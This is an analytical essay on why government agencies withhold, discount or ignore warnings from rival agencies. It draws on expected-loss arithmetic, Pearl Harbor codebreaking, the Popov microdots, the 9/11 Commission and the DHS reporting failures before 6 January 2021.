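# Why government agencies discount, withhold or ignore warnings from rival agencies

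## What it means to withhold, discount or ignore a warning

Modern governments divide the work of protecting the public among many agencies, each with its own staff, budget and legal powers, so the people who first learn of a danger are often not the people who can act on it. An intelligence service overhears a plot that only the police can break up, or a laboratory finds a contaminant in a product that another agency licenses. The first agency then has to warn the second, and the second has to act. The 9/11 Commission concluded that agencies often lost information when passing it between the foreign and domestic sides of the United States government. This finding appears in *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of its official report that weighs what the government could have known before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

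### The terms

A warning is a message that a specific harm is likely enough to justify action, sent by someone who cannot or will not take that action alone. Raw evidence, such as a name on a passenger list, may point to a disaster, but it becomes a warning only when someone tells someone else that the disaster is likely enough to act on. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, made the same distinction between signs and warnings. They complained that research on failures to prevent wars dwells on missing political will and treats the warning itself as straightforward.

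US intelligence agencies have no settled definition of "warning". In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) compared several decades of definitions and found little agreement. Proctor's own definition is close to the one above, requiring that a warning be explicit and go to people with the authority to act. Proctor also observed that offices can use loose definitions to their advantage. If "strategic warning" means warning of events six months to two years away, an office can claim everything inside that window and turn away inconvenient work outside it.

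A rival agency is a public body that competes with another for budget, influence, authority or reputation on the same problem. Agencies can be rivals without ill will. Two agencies whose staff work together every day are still rivals if the same committee splits the money between them.

Withholding means that the agency with the evidence does not pass it on, or passes on too little to be useful. Discounting means that the receiving agency gives a warning less weight than the evidence deserves because of who sent it. Ignoring means that the receiving agency believes the warning, or never assesses it, and does not act. All three look the same from outside because no action follows, but they need different remedies. Ordering agencies to share more information does not help when the receiving agency already has the warning and discounts or ignores it.

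An agency can withhold, discount or ignore a warning without acting in bad faith. In March 2000 the CIA received a report from Bangkok that Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the 9/11 hijackers, had flown to Los Angeles in January. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone sent this on to the FBI, and explained that CIA staff had either missed the cable or not grasped the name's significance. This counts as withholding under the definition above, even though quite possibly nobody decided to withhold anything.

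The words "because of who sent it" distinguish discounting from plain disagreement, so an official who studies a rival's evidence and finds it weak has not discounted it. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who study warnings about violent conflict abroad, ask why some are "ignored, disbelieved or simply not acted upon", and their "disbelieved" covers both fair and unfair disbelief. Proctor uses a lower standard for ignoring, under which a warning has succeeded once it leads a decisionmaker to a distinct decision, even a decision to do nothing. But under the definition above, believing a warning means accepting that the harm is likely enough to justify action, so an official who believes it and does nothing has ignored it, however carefully they thought it over.

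Rival agencies can fail in these ways for five reasons. Officials want credit for successes and fear blame for disasters, so they keep a warning to themselves, soften it or avoid going on record as having received it. Secrecy rules forbid them to pass on what they know, or require them to remove the details that would have made it convincing. Recipients doubt the source, sometimes with good reason. Accepting a rival's warning may concede the rival's jurisdiction, or recognised authority, over the problem. Finally, officials may think that dealing with the harm is not their agency's job.

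### A worked example

Suppose agency A has evidence of a 10% chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000 units, which could be millions of dollars or anything else that can be counted. Agency B can prevent it for 50 units. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, or 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units. That is twice the amount needed to prevent the disaster, so B should act. This assumes that prevention always works and that both agencies ought to care about the whole loss, whoever bears it.

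In general, B should act when the probability times the loss exceeds the cost of prevention. With these figures, the break-even probability is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. B's officials can therefore lower A's estimate from 10% to 6% without doing harm, because the expected loss is then 60, which is still more than 50, and they still act. Discounting changes the outcome only if it brings their estimate below 5%.

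Each failure looks different in these numbers:

- If A withholds, B's officials work from whatever they believed before, say 1%. Their expected loss is 10, so they keep the 50, and on the information they have they are right to.
- If B discounts, its officials read "10%", remember who wrote it, and settle on 3%. The expected loss falls to 30 and again they do not pay.
- If B ignores the warning, its officials accept the figure of 100 and still do not pay, or the message sits unread and nobody does the multiplication.

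Acting on such warnings will also look wasteful most of the time. If B acts on a hundred of them, it spends 5,000 and prevents ten disasters that would have cost 10,000 in total. But the other ninety threats would have come to nothing anyway, and afterwards nobody can be sure which threats those were.

Before any of this begins, A has to decide when to raise an alert. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who has seen some signals of an attack, revises the probabilities of the possible scenarios, and then chooses between alerting a superior now and waiting to learn more. Waiting can be sensible, but it can look like withholding to someone who later sees the date on the analyst's first note.

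### What else stops a warning

Rivalry is only one explanation for a failed warning, and often not the most likely one. Discussions of failed warnings usually start with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, reconstructed what American officials knew at the time. They could read Japanese codes and mostly predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments, but they had no way to tell the relevant reports from the rest. In a later paper, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Wohlstetter called evidence that points to an adversary's action a "signal", and irrelevant or inconsistent signs "noise". In 1941 much of the noise pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia.

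A warning can get lost among other reports even when everyone behaves well. A's evidence is worth 10% only to someone who can tell it apart from those reports. If only two reports in a hundred are real and B's staff cannot tell which, each report carries an expected loss of 20, and paying 50 apiece would be a mistake. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House before the 2001 attacks, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports.

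Disasters often have more than one cause, and noise was only part of the problem at Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, also found that the relevant pieces of intelligence were scattered among several agencies, that bureaucratic barriers delayed some of them, and that security requirements kept others from being shared. In the foreword to that book, the economist Thomas Schelling described a government's surprise as "a complicated, diffuse, bureaucratic thing". His examples of what contributes to it include alarms that sounded so often that somebody disconnected them and dangers that everyone assumed somebody else was handling.

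Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) argues that intelligence failures are inevitable, even after reorganisation, because evidence of an attack is ambiguous, judgment wavers, and reforms decay. Many errors arise from dilemmas in which correcting one fault causes the opposite one. Two cases in Betts's notes illustrate this. Before the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, officials disregarded warning signs that contradicted a finished analysis playing down the chance of war. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers made the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to the latest raw reports and too little to refined analysis.

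Betts puts most of the responsibility on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Before the same war, for example, Israel's military command thought an attack less likely in October 1973 than it had in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not sway his colleagues. This happened within one country's high command and involved no rival agency. Betts also repeats an old joke about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was "only wrong twice". His forecasts were almost always accurate, but in the worked example an official with the same habit would let all ten disasters happen.

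If some failures are bound to happen, as Betts argues, a failed warning alone is not evidence of rivalry. Failures could still be much more common where agencies distrust each other.

Agencies probably often leave warnings unanswered because they lack the capacity to act. B may believe A completely but have only 50 to spend and face a second threat that carries a 20% chance of the same loss. Its officials should then spend the money on the second threat and leave A's warning unanswered. Skilled people can be as scarce as money. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001 but had trouble finding the ten or so analysts it was allowed, and the branch's chief did not report for duty until 10 September. In a crowded office, people can also easily assume that someone else is handling a warning. Proctor calls this the bystander effect and notes that a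 dedicated warning team can make it worse, because everyone outside the team stops looking.

Finally, competent people can disagree. In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air travel, considered whether Osama bin Laden's organisation might attempt a "suicide hijacking operation". They judged it unlikely because they thought the hijackers' aim would be to win the release of prisoners, and dead hijackers could not bargain. They were wrong about the aim, but they had looked at the evidence, and their reason had nothing to do with where the reports came from. In the example, B's analysts might read A's file with equal care and arrive at a probability of 4%. The expected loss is then 40, so they do not pay.

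### Hindsight

All these explanations are harder to believe once the disaster has happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff devised a way to measure it. His doctoral research on the subject owed a good deal to Wohlstetter's book, according to *Hindsight bias*. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an obscure event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the chance of each outcome. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three of them that sentence was false.

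In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely. Being told the outcome also changed which facts students considered important. Those who believed that the British had won rated the detail that their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, against 4.28 among students who were told no outcome. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the increase in probability was still 9.2 points.

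A modest bias can make a sound decision look negligent. Suppose A's evidence justified only a 3% estimate of the chance of disaster, so B was right to keep its money, but the disaster happened anyway. An investigator who doubles the odds after learning of the disaster will put the earlier chance at nearly 6%. That is above the break-even point of 5%, so B seems to have ignored a warning it should have acted on. Real investigators read far more than 150 words, so the size of the effect may not carry over to their work.

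Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a survey by Fischhoff, covers many other studies that have found the bias in a wide range of experimental and real-world settings. The bias is therefore real, though its size in any given case is unknown. The survey also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. The 9/11 Commission opened its chapter on hindsight by quoting Wohlstetter as a warning to itself, but the paper record probably protected it better. A week before the attacks, Clarke wrote a memo urging the national security adviser to imagine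 the day after an al Qaeda strike, and even though he meant it to alarm, he wrote of hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands.

### The same-evidence test

To judge whether the boundary between two agencies made the difference, one can ask whether the receiving agency's officials would have passed on, believed or acted on the same evidence if it had arisen inside their own agency. If they would have, something about the boundary stopped the warning, and rivalry is a serious possible cause. Otherwise, the more likely causes are noise, ambiguity, lack of capacity or honest disagreement. An agency's idea of its own mission is an exception, because officials who think a harm is outside their responsibility may also neglect evidence of it from their own staff.

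The test can count against rivalry even where it is a favourite explanation. In August 2001 the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion, and the FBI took up the case. Later that month the director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA, received a briefing on it under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". According to the 9/11 Commission, this was weeks before the news reached the FBI's own assistant director for counterterrorism. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until 11 September. Rivalry may have played a part elsewhere in that story, but it does not explain why news of an FBI case reached the head of the CIA before it reached the FBI's own leaders.

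The test often gives no clear answer. In an invented case, divers from a river authority find deep erosion around the pier of a road bridge and estimate a 10% chance that the bridge will collapse that winter. The roads department, which competes with the river authority for maintenance money, could brace the pier for 50, and a collapse would cost 1,000. Its engineers read the divers' report, put the chance at 4% and leave the bridge alone, and it collapses in January.

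Asking whether the engineers would have believed their own divers does not isolate the effect of rivalry. The department has no divers, and if it did, the engineers would know which of them tended to exaggerate and could send them down for a second look. A report from them would therefore be better evidence than the real one, whether or not the agencies were rivals. The department's history does not help either, because in earlier years its engineers acted on one alarm from their own inspectors and shelved another. Some of the gap between 10% and 4% is presumably a fair allowance for the work of divers nobody in the department had met, and some may be dislike of the river authority. To blame rivalry for the collapse, an investigator would have to show that a fair allowance would have left the estimate above 5%, which may be impossible.

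## Credit: why an agency keeps a warning to itself

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew described credit-claiming as one way American legislators try to get re-elected. They try to convince people who matter to them, usually voters, that they personally made the government do something those people like. The claim has to be believable. One member of a House of 435 can hardly take credit for a national tax law, so members put a lot of work into local projects they can believably claim, such as a new bridge in the home district.

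Agencies answer to presidents, ministers and budget committees rather than voters. For an agency, credit-claiming means acting so that others attribute successes to it, and its claim has to be as believable as an elected politician's. If one agency supplies half the evidence and another supplies the rest, stops the attack and briefs the president, the first may struggle to show that it contributed.

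### Sales's account of hoarding

Nathan Sales, a law professor who had worked on information sharing at the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, asked why intelligence agencies kept hoarding information after Congress and the president had told them to share it. *Share and Share Alike* (Sales, 2010) starts from what the agencies want. They produce assessments for the president and other senior officials, who reward them partly with budgets but perhaps mostly with prestige. Prestige brings influence over those officials' decisions and autonomy, the freedom to pursue the agency's own priorities. Sales deliberately left budgets off the list of what agencies want, because they sometimes turn down money that comes with unwelcome duties. The FBI, for example, resisted taking on drug investigations for years.

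Sharing information threatens an agency's credit and its control over its operations. Another agency can combine the information with its own, produce a better assessment and get the credit for it. The other agency also learns about operations that it may then want to join or take over.

Sales argued that a trade with a rival is harder for an agency to justify than for a company. A company needs only to expect a profit. Agencies compete for influence, which is close to zero-sum, because if the president listens more to the CIA, he listens less to the FBI. The CIA should therefore trade information with the FBI only if it expects to gain more from the FBI's files than the FBI gains from the CIA's. But the CIA has not seen the FBI's files and does not know what the FBI could do with the information it receives. Sales thought that cautious officials assume the worst and decline to trade.

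Agencies may refuse to trade information even without uncertainty. If influence were strictly zero-sum, two perfectly informed agencies would never both want to trade, because they cannot each gain more than the other. Agencies do trade information, so their officials must care about something besides relative influence, or their superiors must insist that they trade.

Sales compared this behaviour with two problems in business law. In intellectual property, a trade secret such as Kentucky Fried Chicken's recipe is valuable only while competitors do not have it. Secrecy rules let an agency protect information in much the same way. It can also share on condition that the recipient passes nothing on, as a firm might license its recipe to one partner. In competition law, a "refusal to deal" occurs when a firm protects its market position by refusing to sell to a rival. Microsoft once threatened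 to cancel the Apple version of its Office software to strengthen its position in the web browser market. Sales suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, may have had a similar reason for at first refusing to give the FBI transcripts of overseas calls.

Sales called the evidence anecdotal and the conclusions tentative, and some of the examples have an innocent explanation. The Department of Homeland Security won an exemption from information-sharing rules for data on weaknesses in chemical plants and other critical sites. Sales read this as a way of making sure that only the department could advise the president on the subject. But Sales also noted that companies gave the department much of this information voluntarily and might have stopped if they thought competitors would see it. The department would therefore have had reason to ask for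 the exemption whether it wanted influence or wanted to keep its sources.

### What sharing costs the agency that shares

In the worked example, suppose that agency A has only part of the evidence behind its 10% estimate and needs the rest to convince anyone. Working alone, it has a 40% chance of finding the rest, which would earn it 20 units of credit, so its expected credit is 0.40 × 20 = 8 units. If it shares its evidence with agency B, the chance rises to 80%, but A gets only a quarter of the credit, or 5 units, so its expected credit is 0.80 × 5 = 4 units. A therefore withholds its evidence, even though sharing it would double the chance of success.

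Sharing is better for the public. With a complete picture, B would spend 50 to prevent an expected loss of 100, a net gain of 50. Sharing raises the chance of that gain from 40% to 80%, so its expected value rises from 20 to 40.

A shares if its portion of the credit is larger than its chance of success alone divided by the chance with sharing, which here is 40 ÷ 80, or one half. If A had only a 10% chance alone, it would expect 2 from withholding and 4 from sharing, so it would share. Competition for credit should therefore be most harmful when an agency thinks it can nearly manage by itself. It is more harmful still if A's officials count B's credit as their own loss, as Sales's argument implies. Sharing then leaves them with 4 minus B's 12, or −8, and they would share only if A got more than three quarters of the credit.

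Now suppose A's officials also value preventing the disaster, whoever gets the credit. They do better by sharing if they value prevention at more than 10 units, half the value of full credit. Most officials would presumably value preventing thousands of deaths far more than that. Competition for credit is therefore a weak explanation for withholding a clear warning. It is a more plausible explanation for withholding a fragment of evidence, because the official may not know that lives depend on it.

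Timing also matters. In *Interagency Information Sharing with Resource Competition*, Tai modelled two agencies and a superior who divides support between them according to how capable they seem. After seeing what each agency produces in one period, the superior can change the division for the next. The superior also benefits when the agencies share information. Each agency wants the other's information but also wants more of the support.

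Tai found that cooperation is relatively easy in the last period, when an agency has no later allocation to lose by making its rival look good. In every earlier period it is harder, because the superior may mistake the rival's improved work for greater ability and move support to it. Real agencies face a new budget almost every year and seldom expect any period to be the last. If Tai is right, they should share more when a superior has already fixed their budgets for several years. The experiment in *Turf Wars* (2014) supported a related model, in which sharing a project can raise joint output but adds competitors for the reward.

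### Odd days and even days

Before the United States entered the Second World War, its Army and Navy each had a codebreaking unit. They drafted an agreement to cooperate in 1932 but never signed it, even though it left each free to do whatever work it liked. NSA's *Army and Navy Get Their Act Together* (2021) attributes this to their competition for money when budgets were tight.

In July 1940 the two units tried again to divide the work. They agreed that the Army would attack foreign army codes and the Navy foreign naval codes, but both wanted Japan's diplomatic messages. According to Benson's *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II* (1997), the Army would not give these up because they were nearly all it had to work on. Foreign armies used low-powered transmitters that were almost impossible to intercept from far away.

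The Army and Navy eventually split the Japanese diplomatic messages by date, with the Army taking the even days and the Navy the odd ones. If Tokyo asked a question on the 3rd and its embassy answered on the 4th, the Navy decrypted the question and the Army decrypted the answer. Benson dates this agreement to 1940, while the NSA's account dates it to October 1941.

The split looks like what Sales would call a market-division cartel, in which rivals agree not to compete for each other's customers. Laurance Safford, who ran the Navy's unit at the time, gave a more practical explanation in *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States* (1952). He wrote that the Army was short of Japanese translators and under pressure to work on German codes, so it asked the Navy to take half the load. Alternating days was the simplest way to divide the work evenly without duplication.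 According to a passage reprinted by Station HYPO (2025), the two services "worked in perfect coordination".

Safford was defending his own work, but the terms of the arrangement support him. According to a declassified paper in the NSA's collection, they included a complete exchange of translations and technical data. After breaking Japan's most secure diplomatic cipher machine in 1940, the Army also gave the Navy copies of its reconstruction of the machine, which an agency guarding a trade secret would not have done.

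Deliveries to the White House went less smoothly. In January 1941 the services agreed to take alternate months, starting with the Army. Alwin Kramer, the officer who handled the Navy's deliveries, wrote in a November memo, *Dissemination to White House* (1941), that the Army sent nothing there after May. An Army memo had gone missing at the State Department, the Germans had told the Japanese about a leak, and an Army officer had found a memo in the wastebasket of the president's military aide. Army intelligence also thought that most of the material was the State Department's business. These reasons concern secrecy and mission rather than credit.

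The agreement made the gap harder to fill. When President Roosevelt asked in late September to see the material, Kramer got the Army's permission first. In early November Roosevelt's naval aide reminded him that it was the Army's month, and Roosevelt told him to bring the messages anyway. The head of Army intelligence then told Kramer that the Army was starting to send material again. Within days the services agreed that the naval aide would make all the deliveries. Roosevelt had not been completely cut off, because he had also been learning about the messages from his secretary of state.

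It is hard to connect this rivalry to the surprise at Pearl Harbor. Benson found that no decrypted message directly identified Hawaii as the target. Some messages between Tokyo and its spies there gave fairly strong hints, but the Navy's unit translated the most important of them only after the attack. The Army codebreaker William Friedman wrote in *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* that the two services had only a handful of Japanese translators between them and that many intercepts reached Washington by ordinary mail. A single codebreaking agency would have had the same translators and much the same backlog, so by the same-evidence test, rivalry probably did not delay these messages.

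### The Popov questionnaire

In this period, the FBI looks more like an agency that withheld intelligence. The Coast Guard was decrypting the radio messages of German and Italian agents in the Americas, and at first it gave them mainly to the FBI. According to Benson, it became clear that the FBI was not sharing them properly. In June 1941, the Treasury told the Coast Guard to send them directly to the State Department, the Army and the Navy.

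The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had reason to want credit. Charles (2002), in *The FBI, Franklin Roosevelt, and the Anti-interventionist Movement, 1939-1945*, describes him as a conservative in an insecure position under a left-of-centre president. Hoover gave Roosevelt reports on the president's political critics, and in return he kept his job and gained authority and autonomy for the FBI.

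In August 1941 Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav lawyer and double agent, arrived in New York. German military intelligence had recruited him the year before, but he had told the British, and their security service, MI5, was running him. The Germans had given him a questionnaire stored on microdots, photographs of text shrunk to the size of a full stop. Loftis's *FBI Skullduggery* reports that 40% of the questionnaire concerned Pearl Harbor, including the depth of the water and details of the torpedo nets. Anyone planning to torpedo ships from the air would want to know both. British aircraft had attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto in November 1940, and Foy's *Into the Lion's Mouth*, a review of Loftis's biography of Popov, recounts that Japanese strategists were interested in how they had done it.

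Popov gave the material to the FBI. In *Pearl Harbor, Microdots, and J. Edgar Hoover* (1982), Bratzel and Rout accused Hoover of advertising the clever microdot technique to the White House while neglecting the microdots' contents. Loftis, who is hostile to Hoover, adds that the text Hoover sent to Roosevelt came from the questions about aircraft production and pilot training, and that the questions about Hawaii were on other microdots. Foy writes that the US military received no warning of the interest in Pearl Harbor.

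Others disputed the charge, first in *Once More* (Young, Bratzel and colleagues, 1983), an exchange of letters in the same journal. In 1989 Thomas Troy, a historian of American intelligence, defended Hoover in *The British Assault on J. Edgar Hoover*. Troy argued that British writers and Popov himself had turned a list of questions into a warning, and he doubted Popov's story of a stormy meeting with Hoover.

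Troy has a point about the questionnaire. It was evidence but not yet a warning, because nobody had told the Army or Navy that it pointed to an attack. In his 1974 memoir, which the novelist Graham Greene (1982) quoted in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Popov wrote, "I had the right information to forestall the attack," but that was easy to believe once the attack had happened.

The British had seen the questionnaire too, and they did not press its significance on the Americans either, although they were not competing with the FBI for Roosevelt's favour. Greene's letter also quotes John Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran Britain's double agents. Masterman thought the British should have pointed out the significance, but in 1941 they were "a little chary of expressing opinions".

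Still, even without predicting an attack, the FBI could have seen that the Navy might want a list of questions about its own base. Leaving the questions out of a letter to the White House hardly matters if the FBI passed them to naval intelligence in the ordinary way. Otherwise, the FBI withheld them from the Navy, whatever its reason.

Credit-claiming explains what Hoover sent the president better than what he left out. He could impress the president with a new German spying technique, but he could also have claimed credit for a German list of questions about the Pacific Fleet's main base. More likely, he left the list out because he and his staff did not see what the questions meant, or did not trust Popov, who brought them. Kross, in a popular account, describes Hoover as distrustful of Popov and his womanising.

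### Competition as a reason to warn

Competition for credit can also make agencies warn sooner. If B might complete the picture first, A risks losing all the credit by waiting. If there is an even chance of that, A's expected credit from working alone falls from 8 to 4, the same as from sharing, and any greater chance makes sharing better. Roosevelt's experience in 1941 fits this. While the Army and Navy took turns delivering material to him, the Army could stop without losing its months to the Navy. It began again around the time the president was asking the Navy for the material.

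An agency that wants credit has good reason to warn a president or minister, who will remember where the warning came from. It has less reason to help a rival, even when the rival has the missing evidence. Sales describes how agencies compete to get items into the President's Daily Brief, a morning digest of intelligence, and try to crowd out one another's assessments. If the president can order B to spend its 50, A's warning may work even if A never speaks to B. But if B has the other half of the evidence, A may take an incomplete warning to the president.

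If the competition ended, government agencies that could not gain by discovering a threat might share all their information but gather less of it. The economists Migrow and Squintani modelled a similar problem in a company whose headquarters depends on information from its divisions. Paying managers according to their relative performance encourages them to gather information but may discourage them from sharing it, and paying them as a team may have the opposite effects. Some of Sales's remedies are meant to preserve the incentive to gather information, for instance by compensating an agency when a rival uses its work.

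Competition also rewards exaggeration. Sales notes that the items that get into the daily brief tend to have gripping headlines, which tempts analysts to overstate tentative conclusions and leave out contrary evidence. Suppose A learns to write "30%" when its evidence supports 10%. B's officials will eventually notice and start dividing A's figures by three. If A then sends its real estimate of 10%, they will read it as a little over 3% and do nothing, because that is below the 5% at which they should act.

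## Blame: why a warning is risky to send and to receive

Officials may fear blame for failures more than they want credit for successes. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that this is true of politicians, and he attributed it to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. A policy that gives one voter 100 dollars and takes 100 from another can therefore reduce a politician's overall support. Politicians respond by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda, finding scapegoats and passing decisions to others. They even give up decision-making power that could win them credit. Weaver noted in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) that their opponents can exploit the bias too, because people pay more attention to negative messages.

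This argument applies only indirectly to agency officials, because they do not stand for election. But they work for elected politicians, who seem to pay attention to them mainly when something goes wrong. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study by Donald Moynihan and Poul Nielsen in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the results were poor.

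Blame requires people to see a harm and hold somebody responsible for it, a definition that *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) takes from Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration. A warning makes it easier to hold somebody responsible because it is evidence that somebody knew of the danger. After a disaster, the sender can point to the warning, and the recipient has to explain how it responded.

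### Hood's three strategies

In *The Blame Game* (2011), Hood divided the ways of avoiding blame into presentational, agency and policy strategies.

Presentational strategies use excuses, justifications or spin to try to change how people see an event. After a disaster, B's officials might describe A's warning as too vague to act on, or as one of thousands. They may be right, as Clarke probably was about the threat reports before 9/11. A's officials can likewise point to one sentence in a long report as proof that they gave warning.

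Agency strategies (where "agency" means who acts, not a government body) arrange who will be responsible. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions on whether to release dangerous prisoners early. An official who receives a warning can similarly refer it to a joint committee or forward it to a third agency. Sharing responsibility also reduces each official's share of the blame, so an official may be glad to see many other names on the distribution list.

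Policy strategies rely on procedures that leave little to discretion and are hard to fault. Governments that link benefits to inflation, for instance, no longer have to make an unpopular decision about them every year. An agency might send out only reports that meet a fixed threshold, or require lawyers to clear each one. Its officials can then say they followed the rules, whatever happens next.

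Hinterleitner and Sager also distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance. Officials practise anticipatory blame avoidance before anyone blames them, to keep a problem off the political agenda or to prepare for a dispute. Reactive blame avoidance takes place in public once the dispute has begun. Agency and policy strategies mostly have to be in place by then, so officials caught in a scandal depend largely on presentation.

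Anticipatory blame avoidance does more harm to warnings, because it happens while there is still time to act on them. But officials who hand a decision to somebody else cannot easily claim credit if it succeeds. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect more anticipatory blame avoidance in fields where crises are common and staying out of trouble matters more than getting credit. Disaster prevention is presumably one of those fields.

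### What the recipient stands to lose

In the worked example, suppose B's officials expect 10 units of blame if they spend the 50 and nothing happens, because they will seem to have wasted the money. If they do nothing and the disaster comes, they expect 60. Units of blame are on a different scale from units of loss. With the chance of disaster still at 10%, acting brings 0.90 × 10 = 9 units of expected blame, and doing nothing brings 0.10 × 60 = 6. The officials therefore do nothing, although spending 50 would save the public an expected 100.

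Now suppose that A puts its warning in writing and keeps a copy. If the disaster comes, investigators will find the copy, and the blame for doing nothing doubles to 120. The expected blame is now 12 units for doing nothing and still 9 for acting, so B's officials act. A law requiring them to answer the warning could have a similar effect.

But B's officials would be better off without the record, because they could then do nothing and expect a loss of only 6 units, 3 fewer than if they received the warning. An official can avoid a record by asking for a conversation instead of a memo, or delay the warning by insisting on a formal channel that takes a month.

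In general, B's officials act when the expected blame for doing nothing exceeds the expected blame for a false alarm. The chance of disaster must be above 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%, for them to act without the record, and above 10 ÷ 130, or about 8%, with it. The public needs them to act whenever the chance is above 5%, so the record narrows the gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the blame for a disaster would have to reach 190, 19 times the blame for a false alarm.

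The calculation also assumes that people recognise when B has prevented a disaster. More often they see only that B spent the money and nothing happened, so B may get 10 units of blame for acting whether or not the threat was real. The record still makes the difference, but only narrowly, because 12 is just above 10.

### Warning too much

Fear of blame can also make an agency send too many warnings. Suppose that A's officials expect 60 units of blame if a disaster happens and they haven't warned anyone. If they send a vague warning and no disaster follows, they expect only 1 unit, because hardly anyone remembers the warning and nobody can prove that a phrase such as "increased risk this winter" was wrong. They will then warn of any threat that has more than a 1 in 61 chance of happening, or about 1.6%.

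If A sends nine warnings about threats with a 2% chance and one about a threat with a 10% chance, all in the same words, the average chance is 2.8%. That is below B's break-even point of 5%, so B should not act on any of them. The warnings A sent to protect itself have thus kept B from acting on the one that mattered, and A can still produce a copy of that one afterwards. Written records may therefore make recipients more careful while encouraging senders to issue more warnings.

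### From Portland to the Capitol

On 6 January 2021, while Congress was certifying the presidential election, more than 2,000 people who disputed the result forced their way into the US Capitol. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was one of the agencies that might have warned the police. It is the only US intelligence agency with a legal duty to provide intelligence to state and local officials. Its "collectors" search social media and other public sources for threats and write short reports for police forces and other partners.

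In the summer of 2020 the collectors had reported on unrest in Portland, Oregon. Members of Congress and the press criticised the office for compiling intelligence on journalists and peaceful protesters. CBS News reported that an internal DHS review found staff had gathered and circulated intelligence on American journalists. The head of the collectors' centre reviewed 366 of that summer's reports, and the centre eventually recalled 23 of them, about 6%.

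In the DHS inspector general's *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022), 22 of the 24 members of the collectors' branch said that the scrutiny had affected how they reported threats for 6 January. Some described a "pendulum swing" from thinking almost anything was reportable during the Portland protests to being afraid to report by January. A senior official said that the previous managers had pushed collectors to report anything related to violence, while the new ones wanted only threats that collectors were confident were real, a change she thought had gone too far.

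The worked example shows a similar shift. If criticism raises the blame for a mistaken warning from 1 unit to 10, and the blame for missing a disaster stays at 60, A's officials stop warning about disasters that are less than 14% likely. Before the criticism, they warned about anything above 1.6%.

On 29 December the office's counterterrorism analysts sent the collectors an urgent request for threats connected with 6 January, explaining that the information would be useless by the 7th. Five collectors found posts about using weapons and targeting the police and the Capitol, and listed them in a shared document. The inspector general found no sign that any of the five drafted a report. On 2 January a collector who had found a map of the Capitol's entrances wrote in a private message, "I feel like people are actually going to try and hurt politicians." The next day another wrote privately that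 there were threats but "our threshold is just very high now".

One collector did submit a report, at 8:59 on the morning of 5 January, about someone looking for places where armed people could park. A colleague rejected it as hyperbole. The collector appealed to the department's lawyers, who confirmed by email at 12:16 a.m. on the 6th that it met the rules. Since October, the office's oversight officer had also had to clear election-related reports, but the supervisors did not ask for that clearance until 5:22 p.m. that day, three hours after the crowd had broken in. They received it on the 7th, asked both reviewers on the 8th to look again, which confused the lawyers, and then published the report.

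The inspector general could not establish why the supervisors had waited. The double review resembles a policy strategy, since each clearance gives a supervisor someone else to blame. It was also a reasonable precaution in an office that had just been caught reporting on journalists.

The collectors had other reasons for saying nothing. Of the 21 working that January, 16 had less than a year's experience, and several called their training inadequate. Most did not believe that anyone could storm the Capitol, and some pointed out that such threats were common online. After dismissing the posts as hyperbole, they do not seem to have considered the office's two other grounds for reporting, which were information about known threatening groups and signs of possible violence when the general threat was high. Field staff drafted or planned reports of their own, but managers had stopped them from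 posting on the unclassified network after a serious hack of government systems.

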